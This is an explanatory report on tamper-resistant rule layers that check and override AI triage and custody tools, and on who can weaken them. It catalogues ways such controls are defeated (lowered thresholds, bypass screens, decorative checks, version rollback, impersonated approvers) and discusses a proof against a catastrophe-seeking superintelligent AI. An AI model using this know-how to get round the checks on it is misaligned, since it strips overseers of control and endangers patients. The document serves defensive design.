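# Tamper-resistant safety override layers for AI decision tools run by local administrators

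## What a safety override layer is and who can change it

A safety override layer is a set of rules that sits outside an AI model and blocks or replaces the model's output when that output would breach a limit. Hospitals, public agencies and police departments run AI tools that recommend what to do with a person, such as sending a patient home or keeping someone in custody. The rules are ordinary program code that compares a few numbers or codes with a limit. The same input gives the same result every time, which nobody can promise for a large AI model. Designers use such rules for the handful of errors they want to prevent whatever the model recommends.

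The organisation that uses the tool usually has the rights to change its settings, and it may have reasons to weaken a limit, such as full beds, long queues, staff worn out by alarms, or a policy that the limit obstructs. A tamper-resistant layer is built to make unauthorised changes difficult. Whether it can stop the organisation that runs it from weakening a limit depends on what the layer does and who has which rights over it.

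### One decision, from reading to record

In a hypothetical example, a hospital emergency department uses an AI triage tool. A 70-year-old woman comes in after a fall. A nurse measures her blood pressure at 82 over 50 and, twenty minutes later, at 84 over 48. The tool passes these readings to the model with her age, complaint and blood test results, and the model returns "discharge".

The rule layer, which security engineers would call a reference monitor, runs before anyone acts on the model's "discharge" recommendation. It takes the blood pressure from the patient record, not from the model's text, and calculates the mean arterial pressure, the average pressure in the arteries over one heartbeat. The usual estimate is the lower reading plus a third of the gap between the two readings, which gives 50 + 32/3, or about 61 millimetres of mercury (mmHg), and then 48 + 36/3, or 60 mmHg. The rule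 forces escalation when the mean stays below 65 mmHg for more than 15 minutes, so the layer replaces "discharge" with "escalate to a senior doctor", and the tool pages the doctor.

The limit in this example comes from *ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026), a Duke University design for software that checks each action an AI assistant proposes, such as a referral or an order, before it takes effect. The paper gives 65 mmHg as an example of a threshold that each institution sets for itself. The software returns one of four verdicts: approve, revise, veto or escalate. It checks the proposal against a frozen snapshot of the record, so that data arriving later cannot change the basis for the verdict. *Medi-Gemma* (2026) describes a similar layer at the end of a system that answers clinicians' questions, where rules check the finished text before its release. Rules can probably check a structured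 order more easily than a paragraph of prose. Neither design has evidence from live care; Wu and colleagues ran theirs on stored records and call it a proof of concept.

The last step is the log entry. For every case, *AT-CXR* (2025), a triage system for chest X-rays, records the case identifier, timestamps, model and tool versions, thresholds in force, main intermediate outputs, the final decision and the component that made it. For the woman with low blood pressure, such an entry would show a limit of 65 and that the rule, not the model, made the decision.

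### Two meanings of "override"

In the example, a rule overruled a model, but hospital researchers mostly use "override" to mean that a person overruled a rule. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* covers 38,409 alerts about very severe drug interactions at a large teaching hospital between 2019 and 2021, and prescribers "overrode" 88.2% of them. The rules checked the doctors' own orders, with no AI model involved. In a report on an AI tool, "an override rate of 88%" would be ambiguous, because it could mean that the safety layer overruled the model or that staff overruled the safety layer.

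Here, "override" refers only to a rule's action on the model. A "bypass" is a person setting aside a rule's block in a single case. A "false block" occurs when the layer overrides a model output that was acceptable.

How easily a user can bypass a stop depends on its type. According to Feldman, Buchalter and Hayes (2018), in *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, a soft stop usually requires the user only to acknowledge the alert, while a hard stop blocks the user entirely or until they take a significant step, such as calling a pharmacist or specialist. Some soft stops also require a written reason, according to *Interventions to improve appropriateness of laboratory testing in the intensive care unit*.

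*Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* uses "hard stop" more loosely, for any alert to which the prescriber must respond before moving on, so a yes/no tick box would qualify. This report counts such a box as a soft stop, meaning a warning that the user can dismiss with or without giving a reason. A hard stop here is a block that the user cannot pass without changing the action or getting outside approval. The difference matters because a hospital could truthfully report a "hard stop" in the loose sense on a rule that any doctor can click through. In the triage tool, a hard stop in the strict sense would keep the discharge order locked until the woman's pressure recovered or a second doctor signed.

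### What the layer is not

Developers also train safety into the model by adjusting its internal parameters until it tends to avoid harmful outputs. This tendency can shift with each new version, and nobody can confirm by inspecting the parameters that the model will never output "discharge" when given a mean pressure of 60.

Written instructions to the model are a separate category, though people often give them names that suggest a barrier. The triage agent in *From Days to Minutes* (2026) runs on Claude Opus 4.6 and assesses readings from home blood pressure cuffs, oximeters and scales. Its "escalation guardrails" are sentences in the system prompt, the model's standing instructions. For instance, they tell the agent not to escalate merely because a patient has had no recent contact with a clinician. The model has to interpret and follow these sentences, and no separate code intervenes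 if it fails to. They also discourage escalation, unlike the low-pressure rule, which favours it.

An external layer can stay in place when the model it checks is replaced. Wu and colleagues designed theirs so that a hospital could change its AI assistant and keep the same rules, but they tested it with only one model.

In an override layer, the rules are applied after the model and their result stands, so not every combination of rules and AI qualifies. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) describes the reverse order, in which an AI assistant checks the output of a core of fixed clinical rules against the patient's circumstances.

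The remaining safeguard is human review. In the most common arrangement, as Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025) describe it in *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'*, the AI tool recommends a treatment and the clinician decides whether to act on it. A clinician can notice problems that no rule-writer foresaw, such as a cuff of the wrong size. But *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (2025) finds little evidence that the arrangement improves performance overall, and cites some evidence that AI advice anchors clinicians to a particular diagnosis. Lawton and colleagues also worry that a company that simply puts a clinician at the end of the chain risks making that person a "liability sink", who absorbs responsibility for choices made earlier in it. A fixed rule does not depend on anyone's attention, but it does not treat the patient. The low-pressure rule only ensures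 that a doctor has to look.

### Who holds which power

Six parties have a stake in the triage tool. The vendor builds or supplies it. The deployer, here the hospital, runs it and acts on its output. A local administrator is someone at the deployer who has permission to change the tool's settings, perhaps an IT analyst or a pharmacist. The frontline user is the nurse or doctor at the screen. The affected person is the patient, who may never learn that the rule exists. A regulator sets duties for the vendor and the deployer.

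What matters for tampering is the technical power a person holds, and job titles are a poor guide to that. The powers run from weakest to strongest:

| Power | What its holder can do to the low-pressure rule |
|---|---|
| Use the tool | Bypass a soft stop in one case; leave out a reading |
| Change settings | Lower the limit from 65 to 55; switch the rule off for a ward |
| Install software | Put a different version of the rule or the checker in place |
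| Own the machine | Stop the checker, feed it false data, delete its records |
| Hold the keys | Sign an altered rule or record so that it passes as genuine |

The keys in the last row are secret numbers that software uses to sign its rules and records. Anyone can check a signature, but only a holder of the key can produce one. The ranking is only approximate at the top, because owning the machine and holding the keys give different powers. An owner without the keys can break the layer but cannot forge an approval. A key-holder without access to the machine can forge an approval but cannot put it there. Someone with both can alter the layer and sign the changes, so an outsider who checks the signatures will find nothing wrong.

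Healthcare providers divide these powers in quite different ways. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* describes a Riyadh medical centre where some rules came from the supplier's standard knowledge base and clinical pharmacists tailored others to local practice. Seven of the eleven active alert types had local tailoring. *Implementation of multiple-domain covering computerized decision support systems in primary care* reports that Dutch family doctors who use the NHGDoc system can switch alerts off themselves, by module, alert type or patient, so these frontline users hold the second power as well as the first. Neither system involved an AI model, but a hospital that adds an AI tool will probably assign rights over it in much the same way.

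People within the deploying organisation may also disagree. *Finding the 'sweet spot' between customisation and workflows when optimising ePrescribing systems* (Heeney, Malden and Sheikh, 2022) reports interviews about electronic prescribing with 54 professionals at nine sites in four countries. It distinguishes configuration, which is choosing among options the vendor provides, from customisation, which is changing the code. These correspond roughly to the second and third powers. At one American site, any change to how the system handled a drug had to go before a committee. One interviewee, who oversaw several hospitals for a single provider, monitored local alert settings and reversed some of them to keep safety functions uniform. A head office can thus act as a check on a hospital, at least when the two disagree.

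In ClinGuard, the hospital has all five powers. Wu and colleagues place the checker, the signing keys and the log inside the hospital's network, partly to keep patient data under its control. They acknowledge that a privileged insider could cut short or replace both the log and the tools for verifying it, so they ask for an external witness.

### How a layer loses its effect

The most obvious way to defeat the rule is to switch it off. Changing the threshold is harder to notice. With the limit at 55, the rule still appears on every list of active safeguards, but it doesn't trigger for the woman with a mean pressure of 60, and she goes home.

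A rule can also fail because it no longer receives the data it needs. If a new monitor stores blood pressure in a different field, the checker reads the old, empty field and passes it as safe, unless its programmers made missing data a reason to escalate. Staff can also bypass the layer, for example by discharging patients through an older screen that never calls the tool. Heeney and colleagues heard of Dutch wards that each devised their own way around a barcode scanner that did not recognise certain antibiotics; a hospital committee discovered this only later. Someone could also replace the approved checker with a different one or an outdated copy.

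Finally, a hospital can comply with the layer only on paper. The tool escalates a case and the log records it, but someone clears the escalation in two seconds without seeing the patient. Something similar happens with bedside alarms. The main observation in *Alarm Management in Intensive Care* was that staff immediately paused or ignored alarms unless they were red.

All of this can happen without bad intent. *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) classified 68 failures of hospital alert rules at 14 American sites. In one example, the internal code for the heart drug amiodarone changed, but nobody updated the rule that prompted thyroid tests for patients taking it, so the alert stopped firing for patients who had newly started the drug. Analysts sometimes moved a rule into the live system without the drug lists it relied on, and some rules were switched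 off by accident. In an earlier survey by the same group, 93% of chief medical information officers said they had seen such malfunctions at their own organisations.

These rules checked human orders, not AI outputs, and the 68 cases came from interviews, appeals for reports and a search of alert data, so they can't be used to estimate a failure rate. The same failure mechanisms should still apply to a layer around an AI model, because it would read the same codes and fields. Wright and colleagues learned of most malfunctions from users' reports, but users have very little to report when a rule stops firing. A deployer who wants a rule gone could also leave a broken code unrepaired, which would look like an oversight. Deployers also make deliberate changes, as US immigration authorities did with the tool that advised them on detention.

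### Why local change is often right

A vendor could lock the settings to prevent sabotage, but many local changes are necessary. For example, a rule that fires when blood glucose falls below 70 makes sense in a laboratory that reports milligrams per decilitre. In one that reports millimoles per litre, where the same limit is 3.9, the unchanged rule would fire for practically every patient.

Intensive care nurses also adjust alarm limits to the patient's condition, in consultation with physicians, according to *Alarm Management in Intensive Care*. The primary care clinicians in *Integrating Telehealth Care-Generated Data With the Family Practice Electronic Medical Record* wanted to adjust limits for home readings in the same way, but worried about who would set the limits and who would be responsible for them.

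A large number of alerts can also be a reason to move a threshold. *Alert Reduction and Telemonitoring Process Optimization for Improving Efficiency* (van Steenkiste, Lupgens and colleagues, 2025) examined a year of home blood pressure monitoring for 174 patients of a Rotterdam hospital. Nurses had to process 3,646 alerts by hand, and 77% of the resulting actions were administrative, with no change in care. Raising the limits by 10 mmHg for the upper reading and 5 mmHg for the lower would have removed about half the alerts and saved roughly 100 hours of nursing time. This estimate was recalculated from stored readings and assumed that alerts nurses had closed administratively did not matter clinically. Nobody followed patients under the looser limits. Despite these weaknesses, the result is a reasonable argument for raising the limits.

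But an administrator whose manager wants beds emptied would make the same kind of edit. The procedure around the edit can distinguish the two cases, though the new number in the settings does not. That procedure covers who proposed the edit, on what evidence, who approved it, and whether anyone tested it first. Limits on who may change rules, thresholds and switches, and by what procedure, are called configuration control.

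Wu and colleagues build a version of this into ClinGuard. A hospital may adjust numerical cutoffs, but only within declared ranges and after review and testing against stored cases. It must keep the rules that every action pass the check and that the system record every verdict, and the registry of rules rejects any specification that would remove either requirement. For the triage tool, this might mean that clinicians can set a limit anywhere between 60 and 70, but the check always runs. The registry is software on the hospital's own machines. It can restrain an administrator who can only change settings, but one who can also install software could replace both the registry and the rule.

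## Theory: what a rule layer outside the model can enforce

For more than fifty years, computer security has dealt with insiders who can alter a safeguard. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. A user with a legitimate account might write a program that changed the operating system and suspended its controls. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out an expert panel's answer, the reference monitor. Whenever a user or program tries to reach data, another program or a device, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what that user may do.

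### Always invoked, tamper-proof, small enough to verify

Anderson required such a mechanism to check every request and to be tamper-proof. It must also be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody knows whether it works in every case.

A commercial system of the time, the HIS 635 computer with the GCOS III operating system, met none of the requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs called the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement suspended, so the check was not always invoked. If the operating system is counted as part of the monitor, its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions are far too many to verify, and testers had broken into it more than once.

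The low-pressure rule in the triage tool is small enough to test completely. For a single reading, it consists of one formula and one comparison. If the upper pressure runs from 0 to 300 and the lower from 0 to 200, there are about 60,000 pairs of whole numbers, and a computer can try them all in a moment. But the result also depends on the operating system and the patient-record database, which nobody could test completely.

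The rule is not always invoked if staff can still discharge patients through an older screen that never calls the tool. Anderson held that any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standards. On that view, the old discharge screen and the settings page are both part of the layer.

Whether a layer is "tamper-proof" depends on who might tamper with it. Anderson's monitor protected the owner of a computer against its users. An external authority decided who could do what, other measures protected the building and the communication lines, and people with security clearance built and maintained the critical software. The Air Force could arrange all this because it wanted the monitor to work. A hospital with full beds might not want the layer to work, and it employs the people who have access to the machine. The 1972 requirements are still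 a good test of a layer, but they don't include a way to protect it from its owner.

### What a monitor can guarantee by halting

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) identifies which policies a monitor could enforce if it met all three requirements. The monitors in the paper check a program one step at a time and stop it before any step that would break the policy. They have a record of the steps so far, but no information about later steps or about how the program would have behaved in other circumstances.

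A monitor of this kind can enforce a policy only if the policy judges each run of the program by itself. Two further conditions apply. Write P(σ) for "run σ is acceptable", and τσ for a finite run τ followed by more steps σ:

- If P(τ) is false, then P(τσ) is false for every σ. Later steps cannot repair a violation.
- If P(σ) is false, then P is already false for the first i steps of σ, for some finite i. Every violation shows up at a definite point.

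Computer scientists call policies that meet these conditions safety properties, meaning rules of the form "this never happens". An example is "No discharge order takes effect while the mean pressure has been below 65 for more than 15 minutes", because a monitor can identify the forbidden step and stop the system just before it happens.

"A senior doctor will eventually see her" is not a safety property. However long the woman has waited, a doctor may still come, so no wait is long enough to prove the rule broken. Schneider makes the same point about access to a shared computer and notes that setting a maximum wait turns the requirement into a safety property. "No escalated patient waits more than 30 minutes" is therefore a safety property, but a monitor that can only halt the software is of little use in enforcing it, because the patient keeps waiting after the software stops. Schneider also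 says that halting monitors cannot enforce every safety property.

A monitor that watches only one run also cannot enforce policies that compare runs, such as "the recommendation does not depend on the patient's insurance". Checking that policy requires knowing what the model would have returned with a different insurance entry, which an auditor can find out by running the model twice.

The result implies that a layer that blocks every discharge enforces the low-pressure policy perfectly, because forbidding more never breaks a safety property. Schneider acknowledges that an over-strict policy can do real damage, but people designing a hospital rule can't rule out that damage by proving that the layer enforces the rule.

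### Replacing an output

The triage layer withholds "discharge" and sends "escalate" in its place, without halting anything. In *More Enforceable Security Policies* (2002), Bauer, Ligatti and Walker analysed monitors with such abilities. Their simplest monitor, like Schneider's, can only end the program. More powerful ones can suppress an action and let the program continue, or insert actions of their own. A monitor that can do both is called an edit automaton. Replacing an output requires both abilities, so a monitor that can only end the program cannot do it.

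For the low-pressure rule, this extra ability adds little in theory. Schneider regards substituting an acceptable step as not materially different from halting, and both prevent the dangerous discharge. In practice it matters a great deal, because a triage tool that has shut down can't help the next patient.

Holding an action back makes more policies enforceable than halting alone. Suppose every discharge of a patient over 65 needs a second doctor's signature, which may come after the order. A run that ends right after the order breaks the policy, but the same run with a signature added complies. A halting monitor has to forbid the order, since the signature may never come. An edit automaton can hold the order and release it when the second doctor signs. A hard stop with outside approval works this way.

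The whole override layer fits into one function. Let x be the state of the case, such as the readings and the time, and let a be the model's output. S(x) is the set of outputs the rules permit in that state, and f(x) is the fallback:

g(a, x) = a, if a is in S(x)

g(a, x) = f(x), otherwise

For a patient with normal pressure, S(x) might contain "discharge", "observe" and "escalate". For the woman with a mean pressure of 60, it contains only "escalate", which is also the fallback. As long as the fallback f(x) is always in S(x), the final output is too, whatever the model returns. The proof takes one line and requires no knowledge of the model, which is the main advantage of putting the rules outside it.

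But S(x) is a setting, and if someone lowers the limit to 55, it again includes "discharge" for this woman while the proof still holds. A mathematical guarantee about the function therefore does not protect against someone who can edit the set.

### Two ways to justify the fallback

The proof also leaves open whether f(x) is safe in the real world. Control engineers have two established ways of dealing with that question.

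The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001, pairs a complex controller with a simple one that engineers have verified. A switch monitors the physical state, such as an aircraft's speed and angle. The complex controller stays in charge while the state is within a region from which the simple controller can recover, and the simple controller takes over near the edge of that region. In the formula's terms, the simple controller is f, and the layer permits an output only if f could still recover the system afterwards. Engineers have to prove that f can recover from every state in the region, and the switch must act before the state leaves it.

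Shielding is for controllers that learn by trial and error. Designers write the safety requirement in formal logic and supply a model of how the surroundings can respond. For each state x, an algorithm then computes S(x), the set of actions that leave the system able to stay safe from then on. The shield either offers the controller only those actions or replaces a choice outside S(x) with one of them. Shielding needs no separate verified controller, but the safety of f(x) depends on how completely the model covers what the surroundings can do.

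Neither justification applies easily to triage. Engineers can calculate an aircraft's recovery region from its equations of motion, but nobody has equations of that quality for a 70-year-old who may be bleeding internally. The fallback is also different, because "escalate" is a request to a busy doctor. If the doctor takes 90 minutes to arrive, the fallback has failed even though the software worked as designed.

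### Where the rule and the danger come apart

The layer works on the recorded state, which can be wrong. A blood pressure cuff that is too small reads too high, so a true mean pressure of 60 might be recorded as 68 and pass the check. Someone who wants fewer escalations could also change the rule's input without touching the rule, for example by averaging the readings over several hours.

*Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026), a catalogue of thirteen ways to couple language models with rules, describes a real case of altered input. In a system built for a hackathon, ordinary program code rewrote a model's verdicts before the rules received them. When the model could not be reached, the code recorded "yes". The rules then processed the altered verdicts correctly, and the only trace of the change was a note in a text field.

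Some harms can't be captured by a rule. A rule needs a condition that people can state in advance and that the software can read from the record. Whether a woman will cope alone at home depends on the stairs, the neighbours and how confused she seemed, details that may not have been written down. Handschuh and colleagues sort failed model replies into six kinds and acknowledge that one of them, the plausible but wrong reply, can't be detected from the reply alone. Detecting it takes other evidence, a second reader or a person.

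The fallback can also do harm, since each escalation takes a senior doctor away from other patients. The problem is harder in custody decisions, because changing "release" to "detain" takes away someone's liberty, and the opposite change may free someone dangerous. Handschuh and colleagues recommend defaulting to the stricter outcome only where wrongly choosing it does much less harm than wrongly choosing the more lenient one. Where the stricter outcome is itself harmful, as with a withheld emergency call, they would treat the case as unclear or hand it on. Making no decision can also do harm, because the patient is left waiting.

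### Why a fairly accurate rule produces mostly false blocks

Suppose the tool handles 10,000 cases and the model's output is dangerous in 100 of them (1%). A rule that blocks 95% of dangerous outputs (its sensitivity) and passes 90% of acceptable ones (its specificity) would stop 95 dangerous outputs and miss 5. It would also wrongly block 990 of the 9,900 acceptable outputs. Of the 1,085 blocks, 8.8% would be correct, so staff would see more than ten false blocks for every correct one.

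The table compares this with two variations, which also use invented figures. In one, an administrator loosens the threshold, which lowers sensitivity to 70% and raises specificity to 98%. In the other, the rule stays the same but a better model makes only one dangerous recommendation in 1,000.

| Per 10,000 cases | Dangerous outputs | Correct blocks | Missed | False blocks | Share of blocks that are correct |
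|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule and model | 100 | 95 | 5 | 990 | 8.8% |
| Looser threshold | 100 | 70 | 30 | 198 | 26% |
| Better model, original rule | 10 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 999 | 0.9% |

Loosening the threshold removes 792 false blocks and lets 25 more dangerous outputs through. Staff would notice the drop in false blocks within days. The 25 dangerous outputs are harder to notice because they are scattered among 10,000 cases, and some of those patients will get worse at home or go to another hospital. So even an honest administrator hears far more complaints about the strict rule than about the loose one. If nobody adjusts the rule, users may stop reading its messages. The prescribers who bypassed 88.2% of their drug-interaction alerts may have done the same.

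A better model adds to the pressure to drop the rule, because fewer than one block in a hundred is now correct even though the rule hasn't changed. Dropping it may even be justified. If each false block takes ten minutes of a senior doctor's time, the hospital spends about 166 hours to stop nine or ten dangerous recommendations. Whether that is worth it depends on how many of those patients would have died, which the formula doesn't measure.

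Adding rules increases the total share of acceptable outputs that the layer wrongly blocks. In Schneider's framework, monitors that run together enforce all of their policies, so an output has to satisfy every one. Five independent rules that each wrongly block 2% of acceptable outputs will together block 9.6% of them.

Handschuh and colleagues warn of the same effect in a design where rules and a model each give a verdict and the strictest verdict applies. They cite a hackathon project that screened 500 synthetic invoices, including 300 it should not have paid. The model alone paid 178 of the bad invoices and the program's fixed checks alone let 89 through, while the combination paid none. The combination held up 7 of the 200 legitimate invoices, against 2 for the model alone. On a blind set that the developers ran before adding further checks, the combination paid 29 of 600 bad invoices.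 Handschuh and colleagues took these figures from the project's own files and did not rerun the tests.

Seven false holds in 200 is a low rate, but 60% of these invoices were bad. If only 1% were bad, the same rate would produce about 350 false holds per 10,000 invoices and at most 100 correct ones.

### Model proposes, rules dispose

A layer can also reject an output and prompt the model again, so it doesn't need a ready-made fallback for every case. Handschuh and colleagues call this pattern "Model Proposes, Rules Dispose". The model proposes one action, and the rules accept it, reject it with a reason or narrow the choice. The program passes the reason for any rejection back to the model for its next attempt.

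In their worked example, an AI assistant has to tell a student which documents a master's programme requires. The task allows it to look up the requirements and to finish, but not to send an admission offer, so the rules refuse any proposal to send one. The task counts as complete only if the record shows a successful look-up, because the model's own claim to be done is just another proposal. The loop ends after four steps whether or not the task is complete. Like Schneider's maximum waiting time, this cap turns "it will finish eventually" into "it never takes more than four steps".

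The pattern limits what can happen, but it doesn't show that an action it allows is a good one. The evidence for the pattern is thin. Handschuh and colleagues report one demonstration run and no measurement that isolates the pattern's effect.

They also describe a fault they call the decorative check, which software computes and records although nothing depends on the result. A deployer could easily disarm a layer this way by cutting the link between the low-pressure rule and the discharge order and leaving the rest in place. The rule would still run and log its results.

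### A proof that no AI can break the layer

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) make a much bolder claim in *Governable AI*. They say they have proved that their external rule layer holds against an AI of unlimited intelligence that wants to cause a catastrophe. Their main example is a self-driving car. The AI runs on one device and sends commands to a controller on another, and only the controller can operate the brakes and steering. A rule module on the controller either passes each command or changes it into a permitted one, which may be to do nothing. Wang and colleagues write this as rectify(c, r, s), for a command c, rules r and state s. This function is essentially the override formula with the rules as an explicit input.

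The proof combines two arguments, one of which concerns digital signatures. A security chip lets the controller load only a signed rule module, and the module accepts only signed rules. If nobody can forge a signature or steal a key, the rules in force are the rules someone signed. Intelligence does not help an attacker here, because the only known way to find such a key is to try an impossibly large number of them.

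The other argument is that the signed rules make every corrected command acceptable. Wang and colleagues do not prove this. They assume that people can write adequate rules, and they state that the completeness of the rules is outside the paper's scope. The proof therefore assumes that S(x) and f(x) protect the patient, although whether they do is the hardest question in triage. If a committee signs a limit of 55, that limit passes every signature check whether or not it protects the patient.

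Wang and colleagues' treatment of the operating system is also hard to accept. They build their example on Linux and regard attacks on it as blocked because the chip verifies the system's signature when the machine starts. That check can confirm that the copy is genuine, but not that it is free of flaws an attacker could exploit later. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of source code, and Anderson rejected GCOS III as unverifiable at a small fraction of that size.

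In a modest set of experiments, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, plan routes across grid maps with blocked squares. They used ten random maps of each size and ran each map ten times. Alone, the model succeeded in 90% of runs on 3×3 maps, 70% on 5×5 maps and 10% on 7×7 maps. When the rule module rejected illegal moves and asked it to try again, the model succeeded in every run. This is good evidence that a weak planner benefits from being told which moves are illegal, but it has little bearing on security. In separate tests, the controller refused to load a rule module or rule file that someone had altered after signing, and an unauthorised program could not open the control port.

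The main difficulty in applying the proof to a hospital is that it assumes attacks come only through software or the network and that nobody touches the hardware. This assumption is reasonable when the attacker is an AI on a separate machine, but it fits poorly when the attacker is an administrator who has a key to the server room.

Part of the design could still help against such a person. Wang and colleagues keep the signing keys on USB devices that individuals hold, and their design can require several signatures for a rule change. If some of the signers worked outside the hospital, its managers could not lower the limit by themselves. They could still unplug the controller or replace it, which an outsider might detect through remote attestation, in which a machine's hardware signs a report of the software it is running.

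## Security designs that keep the layer beyond local control

Signatures alone can't stop an administrator who has a key to the server room, so designers must first decide where the checker runs. It can run on the vendor's servers, on a separate locked device at the hospital, or in a protected part of the hospital's own computer.

### Where the checker runs

If the vendor hosts the triage tool, the hospital sends the woman's readings over the network. The vendor's computers run the model and the low-pressure rule, and return only a permitted output. The local administrator can no longer install software on the machine, stop it or use its keys, and can change settings only if the vendor provides a settings page. OpenAI's cloud-only defence deployment relies on the same arrangement. However, the vendor now holds all these powers and receives patient data that Wu and colleagues wanted to keep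 inside the hospital, and the tool stops working if the connection fails.

A locked device that loads only signed software sits between the model and the hospital's order system. Wang and colleagues' controller for a self-driving car is an example of such a device. The local administrator can't change the device's settings or install software on it, and it keeps working when the vendor is unreachable. But because the device is in the hospital, staff can unplug it or connect the model directly to the order system. The design therefore works only if the order system rejects any output that lacks the device's signature.

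A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected part of an ordinary computer. The hardware isolates a program's memory from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and from the people who administer it. An administrator can still stop the enclave or feed it false data, but they can't read the keys inside, and any change they make to the code shows up in a report that the hardware signs. Anyone relying on an enclave has to trust the company that made the chip or the cloud provider that runs it.

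A doctor can still type a discharge order into the hospital's own system, wherever the checker runs. In the earlier formula, hosting the checker outside the hospital protects the set of permitted outputs S(x), but the hospital still supplies the state x.

Vendor hosting leaves a deployer the least power to weaken a safety rule. But a hospital with an unreliable connection may be safer with a locked device or an enclave, even though its staff can tamper with either more easily.

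### From a proposed change to a rule in force

Shutting local administrators out completely would also prevent necessary corrections, such as changing the units for blood glucose. Configuration control allows some edits. A hospital pharmacist might want to lower the blood pressure limit from 65 to 62 because the rule escalates too many healthy patients.

The vendor first separates fixed rules from adjustable ones, as ClinGuard does. Here the adjustable part holds the pressure limit and the number of minutes. If both parts were in one file with one set of permissions, anyone who could change a number could also delete the rule.

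Each adjustable number then needs bounds, such as 60 to 70 for the pressure limit, which allows the pharmacist's 62. The time needs bounds too, because an administrator could otherwise leave the limit at 65 and change "15 minutes" to "600 minutes". The checker should enforce the bounds every time it loads the file. If only the settings page enforces them, someone who can write to the file directly can bypass them.

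A change within the bounds still needs a second person's approval. Microsoft offers this step in Intune, its service for managing an organisation's computers and phones. Microsoft's *Use access policies to require multi admin approval* describes the procedure. An administrator who edits a protected item gives a reason, and Intune holds the change until a member of a designated group approves or rejects it. If it is approved, the original administrator must then select "Complete" before the change takes effect. No administrator can approve their own request, even one with the widest rights, and a request expires after three days without progress. Changes that a program makes through Intune's programming interface need the same approval.

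Someone who controls the approvers' accounts can defeat this step. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has a similar feature called multi-party approval, and identity administrators used to be able to impersonate its approvers. AWS (2026) addressed this in February by emailing each approver a six-digit code, which they must enter within ten minutes for their vote to count. The code helps only if different people run the identity system and the mailboxes, and in a small hospital one team may run both. AWS also requires administrators to get the approval team's consent before changing its membership.

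A hospital couldn't currently use this AWS feature to protect its triage rule, because the protected operations listed in AWS's *What is Multi-party approval?* concern backups and payment keys, not safeguards for AI models.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warns in *Enable Multiple Administrative Approval (MAA) for Access Policies* that requiring approval delays changes, and that putting the wrong accounts in the approver group may let unwarranted changes through. Two-person approval is a good defence against a rogue administrator or a stolen account, but a more serious limitation is that both people usually have the same employer. If the hospital's chief executive wants beds emptied, the pharmacist and the IT manager may both agree to the change. An approver from the vendor or a regional health authority would be harder to pressure.

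Once the approvers agree, a key-holder gives the new rule file a version number, say 8, and signs it. The checker verifies the signature and refuses any file with a lower number than the one it already has. Without the version check, a hospital could go back to version 7, which might contain a limit of 55 that the vendor set by mistake and later corrected. Version 7's signature would still be valid because the vendor did sign it. The checker must also store the latest version number where the local administrator can't reset it.

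App Control for Business, a Windows feature, lets an organisation set a policy specifying which programs may run on its machines, and sign that policy. According to Microsoft's *Use signed policies to protect App Control for Business against tampering*, a machine will fail to start or will crash if an administrator, or malware with administrator rights, tampers with a signed policy. The machine will also fail to start if the policy is replaced with a lower-numbered version. Microsoft requires both administrator rights on the machine and access to the organisation's signing process to change the policy properly, so an IT analyst with only administrator rights can't loosen it.

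If the person preparing the policy forgets to specify who may sign updates, nobody can modify or disable the policy afterwards, and the machine will fail to start. Microsoft advises customers to test an unsigned policy first, with two recovery options switched on, and says they can remove those options once the policy is ready for full use. The protection starts only after a restart, and only on machines with Secure Boot, which checks the signatures on start-up software.

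For the triage tool, App Control could ensure that only the approved checker runs. It wouldn't examine the limit of 65, so the checker would have to apply the same signature and version tests to its own rule file. Microsoft also assumes that the organisation holds its own signing key. This protects a hospital from one of its analysts, but its managers can still tell the key-holder what to sign, so someone outside the hospital has to hold the key if the managers are to be bound too.

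### Policies set above the local administrator

Cloud providers let a head office bind the administrators below it. An AWS customer can have many accounts, perhaps one for each hospital in a group, under a single management account. The management account can attach a service control policy, which AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)* defines as a limit on the permissions available in the member accounts. If L is the set of actions a local administrator has granted to a user and O is the set head office allows, the user can perform only the actions in both sets:

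permitted actions = L ∩ O

A local administrator can't allow an action that O leaves out, even by granting someone every permission in the account. The limit also applies to the account's root user, the login with the most rights, but not to the management account.

AWS now lets organisations enforce AI safeguards centrally too. Its Bedrock service runs AI models for customers, and Bedrock "guardrails" filter what goes into and comes out of those models. On 3 April 2026, AWS released a way to impose a guardrail on a whole organisation (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards*, 2026). The management account selects a particular version of a guardrail, and Bedrock applies it to the model calls of every account under the policy (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management*). The member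 accounts can't modify that version.

Local teams can add guardrails of their own. Under the rules in AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026), Bedrock then applies all of them, and where two conflict, the more restrictive one wins. An output has to be acceptable at every level:

S(x) = S_organisation(x) ∩ S_account(x) ∩ S_application(x)

A local administrator can therefore make S(x) smaller but never larger. This cleanly separates fixed rules from adjustable ones, though each extra guardrail adds its own false blocks.

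Head office can still leave gaps. Under AWS's *Amazon Bedrock policies*, it can exempt particular models and let the calling program mark which content the guardrail examines. AWS recommends examining everything when head office doesn't want to rely on the callers. The policy also covers only Bedrock, so it doesn't apply to models a hospital runs elsewhere.

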